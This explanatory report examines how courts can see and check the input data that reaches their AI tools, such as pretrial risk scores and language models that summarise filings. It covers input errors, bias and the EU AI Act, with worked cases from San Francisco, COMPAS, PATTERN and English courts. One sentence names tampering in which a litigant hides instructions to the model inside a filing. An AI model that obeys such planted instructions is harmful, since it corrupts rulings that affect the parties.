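# How courts can see, record and check the data their AI systems receive

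## What a court's AI system receives and who can see it

Judicial AI is software that infers an output, such as a score, a summary, a transcript or a draft, for a court to use in handling a case. It ranges from points formulas that a clerk could work out on paper to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A system's input data is everything about a case that it receives or fetches and uses to produce its output. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines input data in much the same way (Kiejnich-Kruk 2026, *The AI Act*). A judge normally sees the output and part of the input data, but rarely sees all of that data in the form in which the system received it.

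Here are two invented cases involving kinds of tools that courts already use. In the first, police in an American city have arrested a 24-year-old man for theft. To decide whether to release him until trial, the court consults a pretrial risk score, a numerical estimate, based on his criminal record, of how likely he is to miss a court date or offend again. In the second, a woman sues her former employer for age discrimination. The employer moves for summary judgment, asking the court to resolve the case before trial, and the judge has a language model summarise the filings and then draft the ruling.

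### From an arrest to a score

Six months before the bail hearing, police arrested the same man for shoplifting, and the prosecutor later dropped the charge. Details differ from one county to the next, but that arrest would typically reach the judge's screen like this:

1. The event. An officer stops the man outside a shop and arrests him. The judge sees none of it.
2. The police or court record. The officer enters the arrest in a police database, and weeks later a clerk notes that the prosecutor has dropped the charge. The judge could ask for these records, but a bail hearing may last only minutes.
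3. The case-management system, which is the database where the court keeps its cases. Entries reach it by electronic transfer or by retyping. The judge works with its screens every day, but a failed transfer leaves nothing on them, so she cannot know that the note about the dropped charge never arrived.
4. Extraction. A program or a pretrial officer searches for the man by name, date of birth or fingerprint number and pulls out the entries that the instrument needs. Whatever the search missed, or wrongly attached to him, stays invisible.
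5. The coded field. An arrest with no outcome on file turns into "pending charge: yes". Some courts print such values beside the score. The judge does not normally see the entry behind the "yes", or the rule that produced it.
6. The score. The judge sees a total, or a category such as "high risk".

Software is taking over some of the copying and coding that people once did by hand. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), describes an example from Spain. LexNET, the platform through which Spanish lawyers exchange documents with courts, now scans new documents, extracts names and identification codes, and fills in the form that routes each document. Lawyers used to select those fields one by one. A misrouted document matters less than a wrong bail decision, but the change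 is of the same kind, because software now fills in a value that a person once had to choose.

The last stage is often plain arithmetic. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such scores, reports that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American instrument, uses nine factors whose weights appear to come from logistic regression. Logistic regression gives an odds ratio for each factor, the number by which the odds of a bad outcome multiply when the factor is present. The PSA's weights look like odds ratios rounded to whole points. A hypothetical formula of this type might give 3 points for a pending charge, 2 for a missed court date, 2 for being under 23 and 1 for an earlier conviction, with 4 or more counting as high risk. The man has one earlier conviction and, in the court's database, a pending charge. He scores 1 + 3 = 4, which counts as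 high risk, but would score 1 without the stale entry.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded characteristics, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is what the judge can observe and the machine cannot, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as her fatigue. People who want to leave the decision with the judge usually cite U as the reason. But her extra knowledge corrects the score only if she knows what X contained. A judge who has heard about the shoplifting arrest may hold it against the man twice if she does not realise that the score already includes it. If his lawyer tells her that the prosecutor dropped the charge, she cannot tell whether to discount the score.

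### From a filing to a draft ruling

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, gave an example of the other kind of case in Wu's Washington Post article, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. He described a summary judgment motion in an age discrimination case. "I'm uploading everything," he said, and he would then ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. The judge therefore sees the motion, the exhibits and the transcripts of depositions (sworn questioning before trial) at the start.

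The model works from text that software extracts from the pages, not from the pages as the judge sees them. Extraction is easy for a typed document but much less reliable for a scan, where the software may lose a faint line, scramble a table or skip a handwritten note. It may also pick up text that is in the file but does not show on the page. The judge cannot see the extracted text unless the tool displays it.

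Because a model can take in only so much text at once, many tools also split long files into passages, rank them by how closely they match the question, and give the model only the best matches. They may also fetch statutes and decisions from a legal database. Judges told Wu that most legal tools link to the laws or cases they cite, so a judge can open the sources cited in an answer. But the links don't show her the passages that the search ranked too low to pass on.

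The system also receives the prompt the judge types. The provider (the body that makes and supplies the system) commonly adds standing instructions, and some systems alter the prompt before it reaches the model. CEPEJ describes a Swiss system called Chat-TF that replaces the names in a query before sending it to an outside chatbot such as ChatGPT, then puts them back into the answer. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it means that the model receives different words from those the judge typed, by design. If the software ever gave two brothers the same label, the answer would contain a real name and nothing to show that the brothers had been confused.

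The model receives a single text that combines the provider's instructions, the prompt, the extracted passages, the retrieved law and perhaps earlier exchanges from the same session. Judges do not normally see this text.

### A good explanation of a wrong input

Suppose the court in the bail case demands an explanation of the score and learns that the system added 3 points for a pending charge and 1 for an earlier conviction, with a threshold of 4. The explanation of the calculation is complete and correct, and anyone can redo the sum, but the input was wrong because the man has no pending charge.

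An explanation of the output shows how the system got from X to the score, but not how X came to hold its values, which is the concern of input transparency. An input error can also go unnoticed with the language model. Suppose a supervisor admits on page 212 of a scanned deposition that he wanted somebody younger, but the text extraction loses the line. The model lists four other remarks, quotes each one accurately and links to the page. The judge checks all four links and finds the quotations correct. Checking the sources that an AI tool cites is good advice, but it can't reveal a sentence the model never received.

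Mistakes in an AI system's output are fairly likely to be discovered. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, issued documents with false quotations and citations to nonexistent cases, which they attributed to a clerk and an intern using AI. According to Wu, the judges hastily made corrections after attorneys alerted them. Anyone can look up a citation, but nobody outside the judge's chambers can check what the model received unless the court keeps a list and shows it.

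Training data is the past material from which developers built the system: records of earlier defendants for the score, and an enormous body of text for the language model. A flaw in it can affect every case that the system handles, whereas a flaw in the input data affects one case, or the cases that went through the same faulty step. CEPEJ notes that since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to be open about their training data. A court could hold all of that documentation without learning that a line on page 212 was missing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi remark that Equivant, which makes the risk instrument COMPAS, provides limited documentation of the instrument's inner workings. A court that cannot see the formula could still check the facts that somebody entered into it.

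### Error, bias, drift and tampering

The dropped charge is an input error, a difference between the input data and the fact or document it is meant to represent. In a second case, the man did take the goods, the charge is still pending, and every entry is right. But police patrol his neighbourhood far more heavily than a suburb across the river, where people shoplift just as often and rarely get caught.

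This man's record matches the event, so it contains no input error. Across all defendants, however, the records capture one neighbourhood's offences more fully than the other's. If different ethnic groups live in the two neighbourhoods, this is input bias, meaning a systematic difference between groups in how accurately or fully the input data represents them. Comparing this man's record with the police file won't reveal this bias. To find it, someone has to compare many records and have some idea of the offences that were never recorded.

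Uneven patrols may also cause drift, which is a change over time in the input data, or in its relation to outcomes, compared with the conditions under which the system was validated. If the police doubled their patrols last year, pending charges have become more common and each one may predict less than it did, so there is drift. If patrols were just as uneven during validation, the bias was already present and there is no drift. Tampering means deliberately altering the input data, or planting content in it, to change the system's output, as when an officer invents an arrest or a litigant hides instructions to the model in a filing. Uneven patrols may be unjust, but they are not tampering, because they are not meant to change a risk score.

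Whether the uncaught shoplifter's blank record is an error depends on what the field is for. The record is accurate if the field records arrests. But I think the score uses arrests only as a stand-in for offending, and as a record of offending the blank is wrong, since it presents an offender as someone with a clean past. A court has to settle whether a field records that police have arrested a person or that the person has committed an offence before it can count errors in it.

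Validating a risk score does not rule out bias in its data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that historical criminal justice data reflects existing social and institutional biases, and that validation studies often don't adequately examine how the outcomes they measure come about. These studies commonly measure rearrest, and heavy patrols produce more rearrests as well as more arrests. A score that relies on arrest records can therefore look accurate in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods.

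### Who needs to see the inputs

Before ruling, a judge needs to see what the AI system received in the case, in a form she can take in within minutes. For a risk score, she needs each coded value with its source and date, so that "pending charge: yes" comes with a case number and the date of the last update. For a language model, she needs a list of the files that reached it and the pages that failed to convert, and a warning if the tool passed on only part of the record.

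The parties need much the same material, early enough to contest it, and they can often do more with it because they know the facts firsthand. The man in the bail case knows that the prosecutor dropped the charge. The plaintiff's lawyer attended the deposition and remembers what the supervisor admitted. Bankova and Dimitrov (2026), in *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings*, argue for separating the data from the model that interprets it and for opening both to challenge, with equal access for the parties and a chance for experts to check the work. They write about digital evidence in Bulgarian courts, so their argument applies to a court's own tools only by analogy, but one of their examples fits well. When an accused person disputes the transcript of an intercepted conversation, a Bulgarian court must obtain the original recording, let the parties listen to it and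 compare it with the transcript. A party who doubts a coded field or an extracted text similarly wants access to the material it came from.

It is harder to decide who should see the judge's prompt. Rodriguez told Wu that he might ask the tool to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. The plaintiff would very much want to read that prompt, but a judge may well consider it part of her private deliberation, like a conversation with a law clerk. Access to the documents given to the tool does not raise this problem.

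An auditor examines the system independently of any one case, so a single file is of little use to her. To find the uneven policing described above, she needs the stored inputs of thousands of cases, the outputs they led to, and enough information about the defendants to compare groups. She can usually do without their names. The public cannot have names or case files, but it can reasonably ask which systems a court uses, what kinds of data go into them, and how often that data is wrong. Even the first of these requests is only partly met today. CEPEJ keeps a public catalogue of court technology that lists each tool's name, a short description, the year of deployment, the stage of development, the country, and the intended users. CEPEJ does not mention an entry for input data.

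### How widely courts use these systems

That catalogue held 176 "cyberjustice tools" in June 2026, most of them European, and 51 of them were added in 2025. Not all the tools use AI. The older entries mostly concern general digitalisation, while the new ones focus heavily on language models and other text-processing software. Of the 51 additions, 33 support decisions, for instance by summarising texts or extracting information from applications. Fourteen sort or allocate cases, and 5 record, transcribe or translate. Many tools fall into more than one category. Most tools in the catalogue are in operation, though a significant number are still pilots.

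The figure of 176 is a rough guide to the spread of judicial AI. The entries come from national contacts and an online form, and CEPEJ warns that some countries list the parts of one large system separately while others run similar tools under different names. The catalogue also cannot show court staff's unauthorised use of commercial chatbots, which CEPEJ calls "shadow AI". Countries have no systematic way of collecting and analysing data on the tools' impact, which is a more important gap for anyone who wants to know whether the inputs are sound. CEPEJ adds that AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but that no evidence so far shows it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

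A Northwestern University survey that Rodriguez co-authored received answers from 112 US federal judges. Wu reports that more than 60% had used at least one of a set of popular AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22% used AI daily or weekly. The respondents are a small part of the federal bench, so the percentages are rough, but occasional use is no longer rare. State courts are also adopting AI, some of them through pilots of Learned Hand, an AI tool built for judges.

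Risk scores have a longer record, and the research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review suggests that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. This gives some reason to worry less about wrong inputs, but a modest average effect is compatible with a large effect on the man whose score went from 1 to 4. The review also found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. A draft ruling affects the judge's work more directly than a score does, because its sentences may end up in the judgment.

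### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Some duties fall on the provider and others on the deployer, the body that uses the system, which here is usually a court or a ministry. Kiejnich-Kruk explains that the deployer must ensure that input data is adequate and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls that data. A court controls which filings it uploads but has much less control over what the police typed.

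The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, draws the line by purpose:

| Treatment under point 8(a) | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Drafting judgments from the facts and submissions; drafting small-claims decisions; analysing the facts of a case to select precedents and suggest how they apply |
| Outside the category | Transcribing hearings; assigning cases by workload or specialisation; answering the public's procedural questions; anonymising decisions; searching evidence or arranging it in a chronology without evaluating it |
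| Within it, but exempt as narrow or preparatory tasks, or as polish on finished human work | Sorting incoming claims by type; extracting the names of parties for summonses; proofreading a judgment |

A European judge who worked as Rodriguez does could use AI in ways that fall both outside and inside the category in a single morning. A bare chronology of the evidence falls outside it. A request for statements that appear discriminatory asks the tool to evaluate the evidence, which probably brings it inside, and a draft ruling certainly does. In its example of a tool for repetitive cases, the European Commission says that such a system must be assessed in its combined configuration, so a provider could not avoid the category by pointing to the harmless parts. The pretrial score is less clear, since the page has no example of one. It seems to fit the wording of point 8(a), but since February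 2025 the Act has also banned predicting that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits. How close a score based on a criminal record comes to that ban is open to argument.

Classifying each AI tool by its purpose works poorly when one tool's output becomes another's input. The European Commission leaves transcription out of the high-risk category because the tool does no analysis, though it accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights. But a summarising system may receive the transcript next. A court could therefore run a drafting tool that is subject to the full set of duties on text from a transcription tool that is subject to none of them, and only the deployer's duty over input data would cover that text. Kiejnich-Kruk also places transcription and machine translation outside the category, and she warns that deployers may be tempted to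 choose the lighter classification because the duties are heavy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that they are not binding and that they exclude tools used by lawyers, who do not act on a court's behalf.

The high-risk duties, including record-keeping, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records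 that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Legislators nonetheless chose a fixed date rather than one tied to the arrival of the standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses, so courts should not count on another delay.

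If a provider has put a given type and model of system into service before the date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities also have a final deadline, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) puts in August 2030. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for nearly three years before the duties apply.

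## Errors in incoming case data

A court can get a bad score because an input was wrong, because the formula was wrong, or because a sound formula guessed wrong. Each fault needs a different repair. Keep X for the values that the system received, and write X* for the values it would have received if every record and every copying step had been right. Let f be the formula as its designers intended it, and f′ the formula that the form or software actually applies. The court gets f′(X) when it should have got f(X*), and the difference splits into two parts:

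f′(X) − f(X*) = [f(X) − f(X*)] + [f′(X) − f(X)]

The first bracket is the effect of input errors. The second is a scoring error, such as a misprinted number of points on a scoring sheet. If both are zero and police rearrest a "low risk" defendant a week after his release, the wrong prediction is a model error. Better records cannot remove this error, because people with identical records later behave differently.

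A similar test works for a language model's summary, where this subtraction is impossible. Someone gives the model the complete and correct file and repeats the request several times, because the answers vary. The error came from the input if the missing remark now appears, and from the model if it doesn't.

An input error may also leave the output unchanged. If a score depends only on whether a defendant has any earlier conviction, recording three convictions instead of two does not change it. A court that checks inputs only when an output seems odd will therefore miss many errors, including some in fields that matter a great deal for the next defendant.

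### Five kinds of input error

| Kind | In a risk score | In a file for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | An arrest in another state never reaches the database | An exhibit never reaches the case file |
| Stale | A dropped charge still shows as pending | The model receives a complaint that the plaintiff has since amended |
| Mismatched to the person | The search returns the record of a man with the same name and birth date | The file contains another patient's medical report |
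| Miscoded | A clerk enters a fine as a jail sentence | A clerk labels the defendant's exhibit as the plaintiff's |
| Lost in conversion | Scanning software reads a 3 in a date as an 8 | Text extraction skips a page |

Conversion covers several steps that fail in different ways. Speech recognition tends to produce real words even when they are the wrong ones, so its mistakes are hard to spot in a transcript. Machine translation can turn a clumsy sentence into a fluent one with a different meaning, and a judge who reads only the second language has no reason to doubt it. Truncation happens when a file exceeds a tool's limit, such as a 600-page file in a tool that can process 400. Some tools warn the user, while others drop the rest without warning, which may remove the exhibits at the end of the file. Mistakes can also accumulate across steps. When a tool summarises a translation of a transcript,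 the summary repeats mistakes from both.

### Wrong answers on a form

San Francisco adopted the PSA, the nine-factor pretrial score described earlier, in May 2016. The California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco* explains that local officials also wrote a policy that translates the score into a recommendation. On 4 July 2017, police arrested Lamonte Mims, aged 19, for gun possession and parole violations. A week later, a judge followed the recommendation and released him on condition that he check in regularly. Five days after that, someone shot and killed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer. Prosecutors charged Mims and another person, and both pleaded not guilty.

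ABC7 News reported that the form's ninth question asked whether Mims had served time for a prior sentence. The answer on the form was no, but he had served three months. The non-profit that prepared the scores told the judges that it would not have recommended release if the answer had been correct. The error was a miscoded input, and the only "AI" involved was a simple points formula, which worked as intended.

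The accounts differ on who made the mistake. ABC7 News reported that Mims himself answered no. In KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), an NPR story, the head of the non-profit said her staff appeared to have entered incorrect data after miscounting his days in jail. She promised to retrain them to read the different ways jail sentences appear on RAP sheets, the printed records of a person's arrests and prosecutions. Her account seems more likely, since that training would be pointless if staff had just asked the defendant.

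The error was discovered only after the killing. KPBS points out that the judge in theory had the RAP sheet as well as the score, so the correct fact was probably available at the hearing. Nobody can know whether she would have ruled differently. A spokesman for the district attorney said that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions", but did not say how many.

*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, a 2017 opinion article in the New York Times, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York. The parole board turned him down in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He later found an error in one of the inputs. When he returned to the board in 2017, the error had not been corrected and his score was the same, but the board granted him parole and he left prison in mid-May.

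Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, call his case a proven example of an input error and add that he didn't notice the mistake on his form until the board had refused him. How far the error moved his score remains unproven. The company treats the weights as proprietary, and without them he could not show that the entry mattered or persuade anyone to correct it. In the equation above, he knew that X differed from X* but had no access to f. Rudin and colleagues conclude that showing a person the inputs is not enough unless the scoring mechanism is open too, although he was able to find the error without the weights.

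### PATTERN

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN, a points-based statistical tool, to estimate prisoners' risk of rearrest after release. Although PATTERN is a prison tool rather than a court tool, it is relevant here because it had scoring errors and input errors at the same time, and outsiders can tell the two apart.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* describes misprints in the tool's scoring sheets. On the general scale for men, for example, anyone with fewer than 11 points counted as minimum risk, when the limit should have been 9. A man with 10 points was therefore put in the wrong category even if every entry on his form was right. The Bureau of Prisons corrected the sheets and reassessed 1,745 people.

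The weights were also wrong, partly because the developers had counted programmes that prisoners joined as programmes they had completed. When consultants re-estimated the weights from corrected data, 37 of a possible 60 changed, and 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women moved to a different risk category. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *The First Step Act, The Pandemic, and Compassionate Release*, Hamilton (2022) put the total at 14,170 prisoners. Just over 4% of prisoners crossed the line that determines whether someone can receive earned time credits, although the pandemic had already disrupted the programmes through which prisoners earned them. The bureau had begun using the tool in January 2020, and two years later Hamilton testified that it was still using the faulty weights.

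None of those numbers measures input error, but a comparison by researchers at the bureau comes closer. Staff completed the forms by hand until August 2021. The researchers calculated each prisoner's category from the bureau's administrative records and compared it with the one staff had recorded. The two disagreed for more than 20% of prisoners.

Hamilton takes this to mean that staff misclassified more than a fifth of the prison population. That slightly overstates what the comparison shows, because the researchers' program was an imperfect standard. The bureau later changed some of the data sources the program used. Staff had stored only the final category digitally, without the answers behind it, so the researchers had to fetch a sample of paper forms from regional offices to find out what had gone wrong. Mismatches were most common in complicated items, such as disciplinary incidents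 and programmes completed, which suggests that staff often miscoded those items. Some staff may have added up the points wrongly, which would be a scoring error.

The incident reports also show how hard it can be to assign blame. Hamilton says that staff counted infractions from pretrial detention, which the statistical model had left out. The National Institute of Justice maintains that the coding mistakes affected only the developers' data and that the bureau scored those items correctly. If staff followed a manual that defined an infraction differently from the data used to set the weights, the formula could be wrong even if they filled in every form correctly. Deciding who was at fault requires knowing what the field was supposed to mean when staff filled it in.

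The bureau has since automated the whole process, so tired staff no longer misread forms, and the data is more current. The old education field came from an assessment that could be up to a year old, so a prisoner who had just finished high school might carry extra risk points for months. The new field comes from a database that is updated daily. The National Institute of Justice reports that automation improved reliability, which here means that the same records always produce the same score. A reliable score can still be based on incorrect records, and staff no longer read the database entries before they are used in the score.

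### Documents missing from English case files

The other episode involved case-management software, not AI. HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts in England and Wales, introduced the software in 2018 for judges, lawyers and staff. The BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* reports that a fault in it hid medical records, contact details and other evidence from view. It appears that a tribunal that hears benefit appeals was affected most. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a justice minister attributed the fault to how various services interacted with the central case database.

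The error here was missing data, and it affected human readers, though a summarising tool could have been in their place. It lasted for years. According to a leaked internal report, senior technical staff gave warnings from 2019 onwards. The minister's answer says that HMCTS identified the problem in 2023, and the Law Gazette reports that technical issues arose between 2020 and January 2025. The fault became public through a leak rather than a check. An employee's whistleblower complaint led to the internal report, which somebody then leaked to the BBC. Managers had decided not to tell judges and lawyers, on the ground that telling them would be "more likely to cause more harm than good".

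The extent of the harm the fault did is disputed. HMCTS says that it found no evidence of any effect on outcomes, and that the hidden documents were available by other means, such as the parties' own bundles. But its first investigation covered only a subset of the latest three months of benefit cases. It identified 609 cases with potential issues, examined 109 of them, and found one with a "potentially significant impact". If those 109 were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, or some 30 of the 609. The sample may not have been random, and the fault had existed for far longer than three months. HMCTS later widened its checks to the whole period, about 700,000 cases, according to a minister's written answer, *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (Sackman, 2025). In the other written answer, the minister describes the incidence as very low.

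The parties' bundles are a reasonable defence against missing documents when people read the case files. If a lawyer refers to a medical report that the judge can't find, the lawyer will say so. But a summarising tool that reads only from the database can't check it against the bundles, and its summary would look complete even if documents were missing. The BBC's sources also describe a separate fault that removed more than 4,000 documents from hundreds of family cases, including child protection cases, and say that nobody investigated the effect on outcomes.

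### How often inputs are wrong

None of these episodes gives an error rate for criminal records themselves. The PATTERN comparison comes closest, but it counts wrong categories, not wrong fields. It does allow a rough estimate of the error rate per field. If a form has 15 fields, each wrong independently with probability e, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^15, which reaches 20% when e is about 1.5%. An error rate of 1.5% per field would therefore explain the result if every disagreement came from a wrong field and every error changed the category. Many errors don't change the category, so the true rate per field was probably higher.

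Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items. If 1% of entries were wrong and the errors were independent, about 75% of forms would contain at least one mistake and about 40% would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they write that a 1% error rate on more than 100 questions could put multiple wrong entries on almost everybody's form. At the same error rate, a nine-item form like the PSA's would have only about a 9% chance of containing any mistake. However, each answer on a short form counts for more, as it did in San Francisco.

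For transcripts the usual measure is the word error rate. A person types a reference version of the recording, and the rate is

(S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software substituted, dropped and inserted, and N is the number of words in the reference. Suppose that an hour of testimony contains 9,000 words. A rate of 5% then means 450 mistakes. If a witness says "I did not sign it" and the software drops "not", that counts as one error in 9,000, exactly like a dropped "um".

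A court should therefore ask for separate error rates on names, numbers, dates and negations. It should also measure these rates on its own hearings, because people in court interrupt each other and mumble, and a rate from clean recordings may be much too low. Comparing the software's transcripts with a person's for ten-minute extracts from a few dozen hearings would give a usable estimate.

### Checks before the output

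The simplest check is to apply range and consistency rules. A program can use them to reject a conviction dated before the defendant's birth, or a sentence without a charge. It can check every case instantly, but it misses wrong values that are plausible, such as the "no" given for question nine on the San Francisco form. A rule that compared that answer with the defendant's earlier jail term could have flagged the error, but only if the term had been sent to the program as data instead of only being printed on a sheet.

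Rudin and colleagues in effect checked COMPAS scores for consistency from outside, using public data from Broward County, Florida. They found people with long or serious criminal histories who had the lowest possible score. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, and for older people these hardly vary. Gaps in the researchers' data could explain scores that seem too high, since COMPAS might use risk factors missing from that data, but not scores that seem too low. They concluded that such low scores should be impossible unless someone had entered inputs wrongly or left them out. This inference assumes that the documentation is right, and they argue that it is probably wrong about age. They concede that they cannot determine whether the low scores are errors.

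Reconciliation means opening the source document and comparing it with the input. It is the most powerful check for miscoded and stale entries, but it is slow. The Bulgarian practice mentioned earlier, of playing the original recording when an accused person disputes a transcript, is one example. Bankova and Dimitrov add that if the recording and transcript differ, the court appoints an expert in voice recordings, and that an inaccuracy may lead it to exclude the evidence. Reconciliation misses errors in the source itself. It can also miss errors when the clerk doesn't go back to the original source. If the clerk compares the coded field with the case-management screen and the screen is wrong, the two will agree.

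Double entry is useful mainly for measuring the error rate. Two people code the same sample of records without seeing each other's answers. If each errs independently on 1% of yes-or-no fields, they will disagree on about 2%, and both will be wrong on only one field in 10,000. The disagreement rate can therefore be used to estimate the error rate in cases outside the sample. Double entry doesn't catch errors that both coders make, such as misunderstanding how jail sentences appear on a RAP sheet, or individual mistakes in cases outside the sample.

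For language models, a program can compare the number of documents, pages and words before and after extraction. If a 240-page deposition yields 239 pages of ordinary length and one with four words on it, somebody should look at that page. Scans have no initial word count, but a second extraction program can supply one. The method finds lost pages and truncated files but not wrong words. It would probably also miss the loss of the supervisor's remark on page 212, since one line is only about ten words in 60,000. The "before" count must also come from a source other than the system being checked. In the English case, a count taken from the faulty screen would have shown no discrepancy, but a comparison with the receipts for filed documents might have exposed the fault.

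The last check is to read the inputs back to the person concerned. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that defendants and their lawyers need to know what data a system used, where it came from, and how the recommendation followed from it. Glenn Rodríguez overlooked the mistake on a long form until it had already hurt him, so a page of plain statements is likely to work better than 137 answers. A defendant also has little reason to correct an error in his favour. The prosecutor might have objected to Mims's form even if Mims did not, which is a good argument for reading the inputs to both sides.

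### One wrongly coded conviction

The hypothetical formula from earlier adds 3 points for a pending charge, 2 for a missed court date, 2 for being under 23, and 1 for an earlier conviction, and a score of 4 or more counts as high risk. Police arrest a 30-year-old woman who has another charge pending and has never missed a court date. Three years ago a court fined her for breaking a city noise rule. That was not a crime, and under the instrument's manual, only crimes count. But the outcome column on her record reads "guilty", so a pretrial officer enters "earlier conviction: yes". Her score is then 3 + 1 = 4, which counts as high risk, instead of the correct 3.

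A range rule accepts the entry because "yes" is a valid answer and the record contains a guilty outcome to support it. Page counts don't reveal the error because nothing is missing. Double entry on a 5% sample has a one-in-20 chance of including her, and even then the second officer may well read the same column the same way. Reading the inputs back could work if her lawyer asks what the conviction was for, though she might agree that she was once found guilty of something. Reconciliation would catch the error if it compared the entry with the judgment, which names the noise rule, rather than with the outcome column.

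Opening every judgment for every defendant takes a lot of time, but the software can find the entries worth checking by changing one answer at a time and recalculating the score. The woman would score 3 without the earlier conviction and 1 without the pending charge, both below the high-risk threshold. Changing her age group or adding a missed court date would leave her in the high-risk category. The officer therefore needs to open the documents behind only two of the four entries, including the judgment about the noise.

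The same test would have flagged question nine in San Francisco, if the non-profit was right that this answer alone changed the recommendation. The test would have to apply the local policy document as well as recalculate the score, because the judge received a recommendation based on both. Testing one answer at a time misses pairs of errors that matter only in combination. On a short form with a low threshold, the test may also flag nearly every entry, so the officer would still have to open all the files.

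## Bias in incoming case data

An officer can correct one woman's score by reading the judgment about the noise fine, but he can't learn from her file whether his office makes the same mistake more often for some defendants than for others. Such a systematic difference is input bias, and finding it requires comparing many cases.

Bias in incoming case data takes three forms. Unequal error means that records or transcripts capture one group's facts or speech less accurately. Unequal recording means that the same conduct enters the file more often for one group. Unequal presentation means that one group's documents are fuller or better written, as when people with lawyers face people without them.

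Unequal error, unequal recording and unequal presentation can all occur in files that contain no false entry. Suppose a transcription program writes "[inaudible]" for words it cannot reliably identify, 40 times in one witness's testimony and 4 times in another's. Even if every other word is right, a summarising tool receives less of the first witness's account. In practice, unequal error usually includes wrong words as well. With unequal recording, police catch only one of two shoplifters, so both men's arrest records are accurate but only one shows an arrest. With unequal presentation, a tenant writes half a page about her damp flat, and the landlord's lawyer files 30 pages with photographs and case law. Both may be truthful, but the tool receives 60 times as much material from the landlord.

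### Court reporters in Philadelphia

Strong evidence of errors in court transcripts comes from *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), an experiment that tested how well human court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Jones and Kalbfeld's online account of the same title describes the design. Nine native speakers recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, covering 13 grammatical features of the dialect, such as the missing "is" in "he a delivery man". Twenty-seven working court reporters, a third of the city's official pool, heard each sentence twice and then had ten seconds of silence to finish transcribing it. They said the sound was better than in court.

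The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) covers 2,241 transcriptions, 83 by each reporter. The reporters got 82.9% of the words right, although their certification requires 95%, and only 59.5% of the sentences were entirely correct. In 31% of the transcriptions, the mistakes changed who did what, when or where. One reporter turned "he don't be in that neighborhood" into "We going to be in this neighborhood", so a denial about one man became a statement about several people's plans. When asked to paraphrase the sentences in standard English, the reporters got about a third right. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

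These figures may overstate the error rate in ordinary testimony, because the researchers chose sentences full of features likely to cause errors, and the reporters heard them without context. Jones and Kalbfeld don't describe a comparison in which the same reporters transcribed mainstream English under the same conditions. The 95% standard is a rough substitute for that comparison, since the certification test relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. The experiment shows that reporters often get this dialect wrong, but not exactly how much worse they do with it than with mainstream English.

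Speech recognition software has a similar weakness. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of five prominent systems, in which the average word error rate was higher for speakers of African American English than for white speakers. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the field, describes the same pattern, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2020 to 2022, and newer systems may do better. One common cause of errors is that speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so "cold" sounds like "coal". This can also make "missed" sound like "miss", so the transcript loses the past tense.

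An accurate transcript can still mislead a reader who doesn't know the dialect. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal in which a judge thought it impossible to determine the tense of "he finna shoot me". Speakers of African American English can drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence means that he is about to shoot. A language model summarising an accurate transcript could make the same mistake.

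### Arrests as a measure of offending

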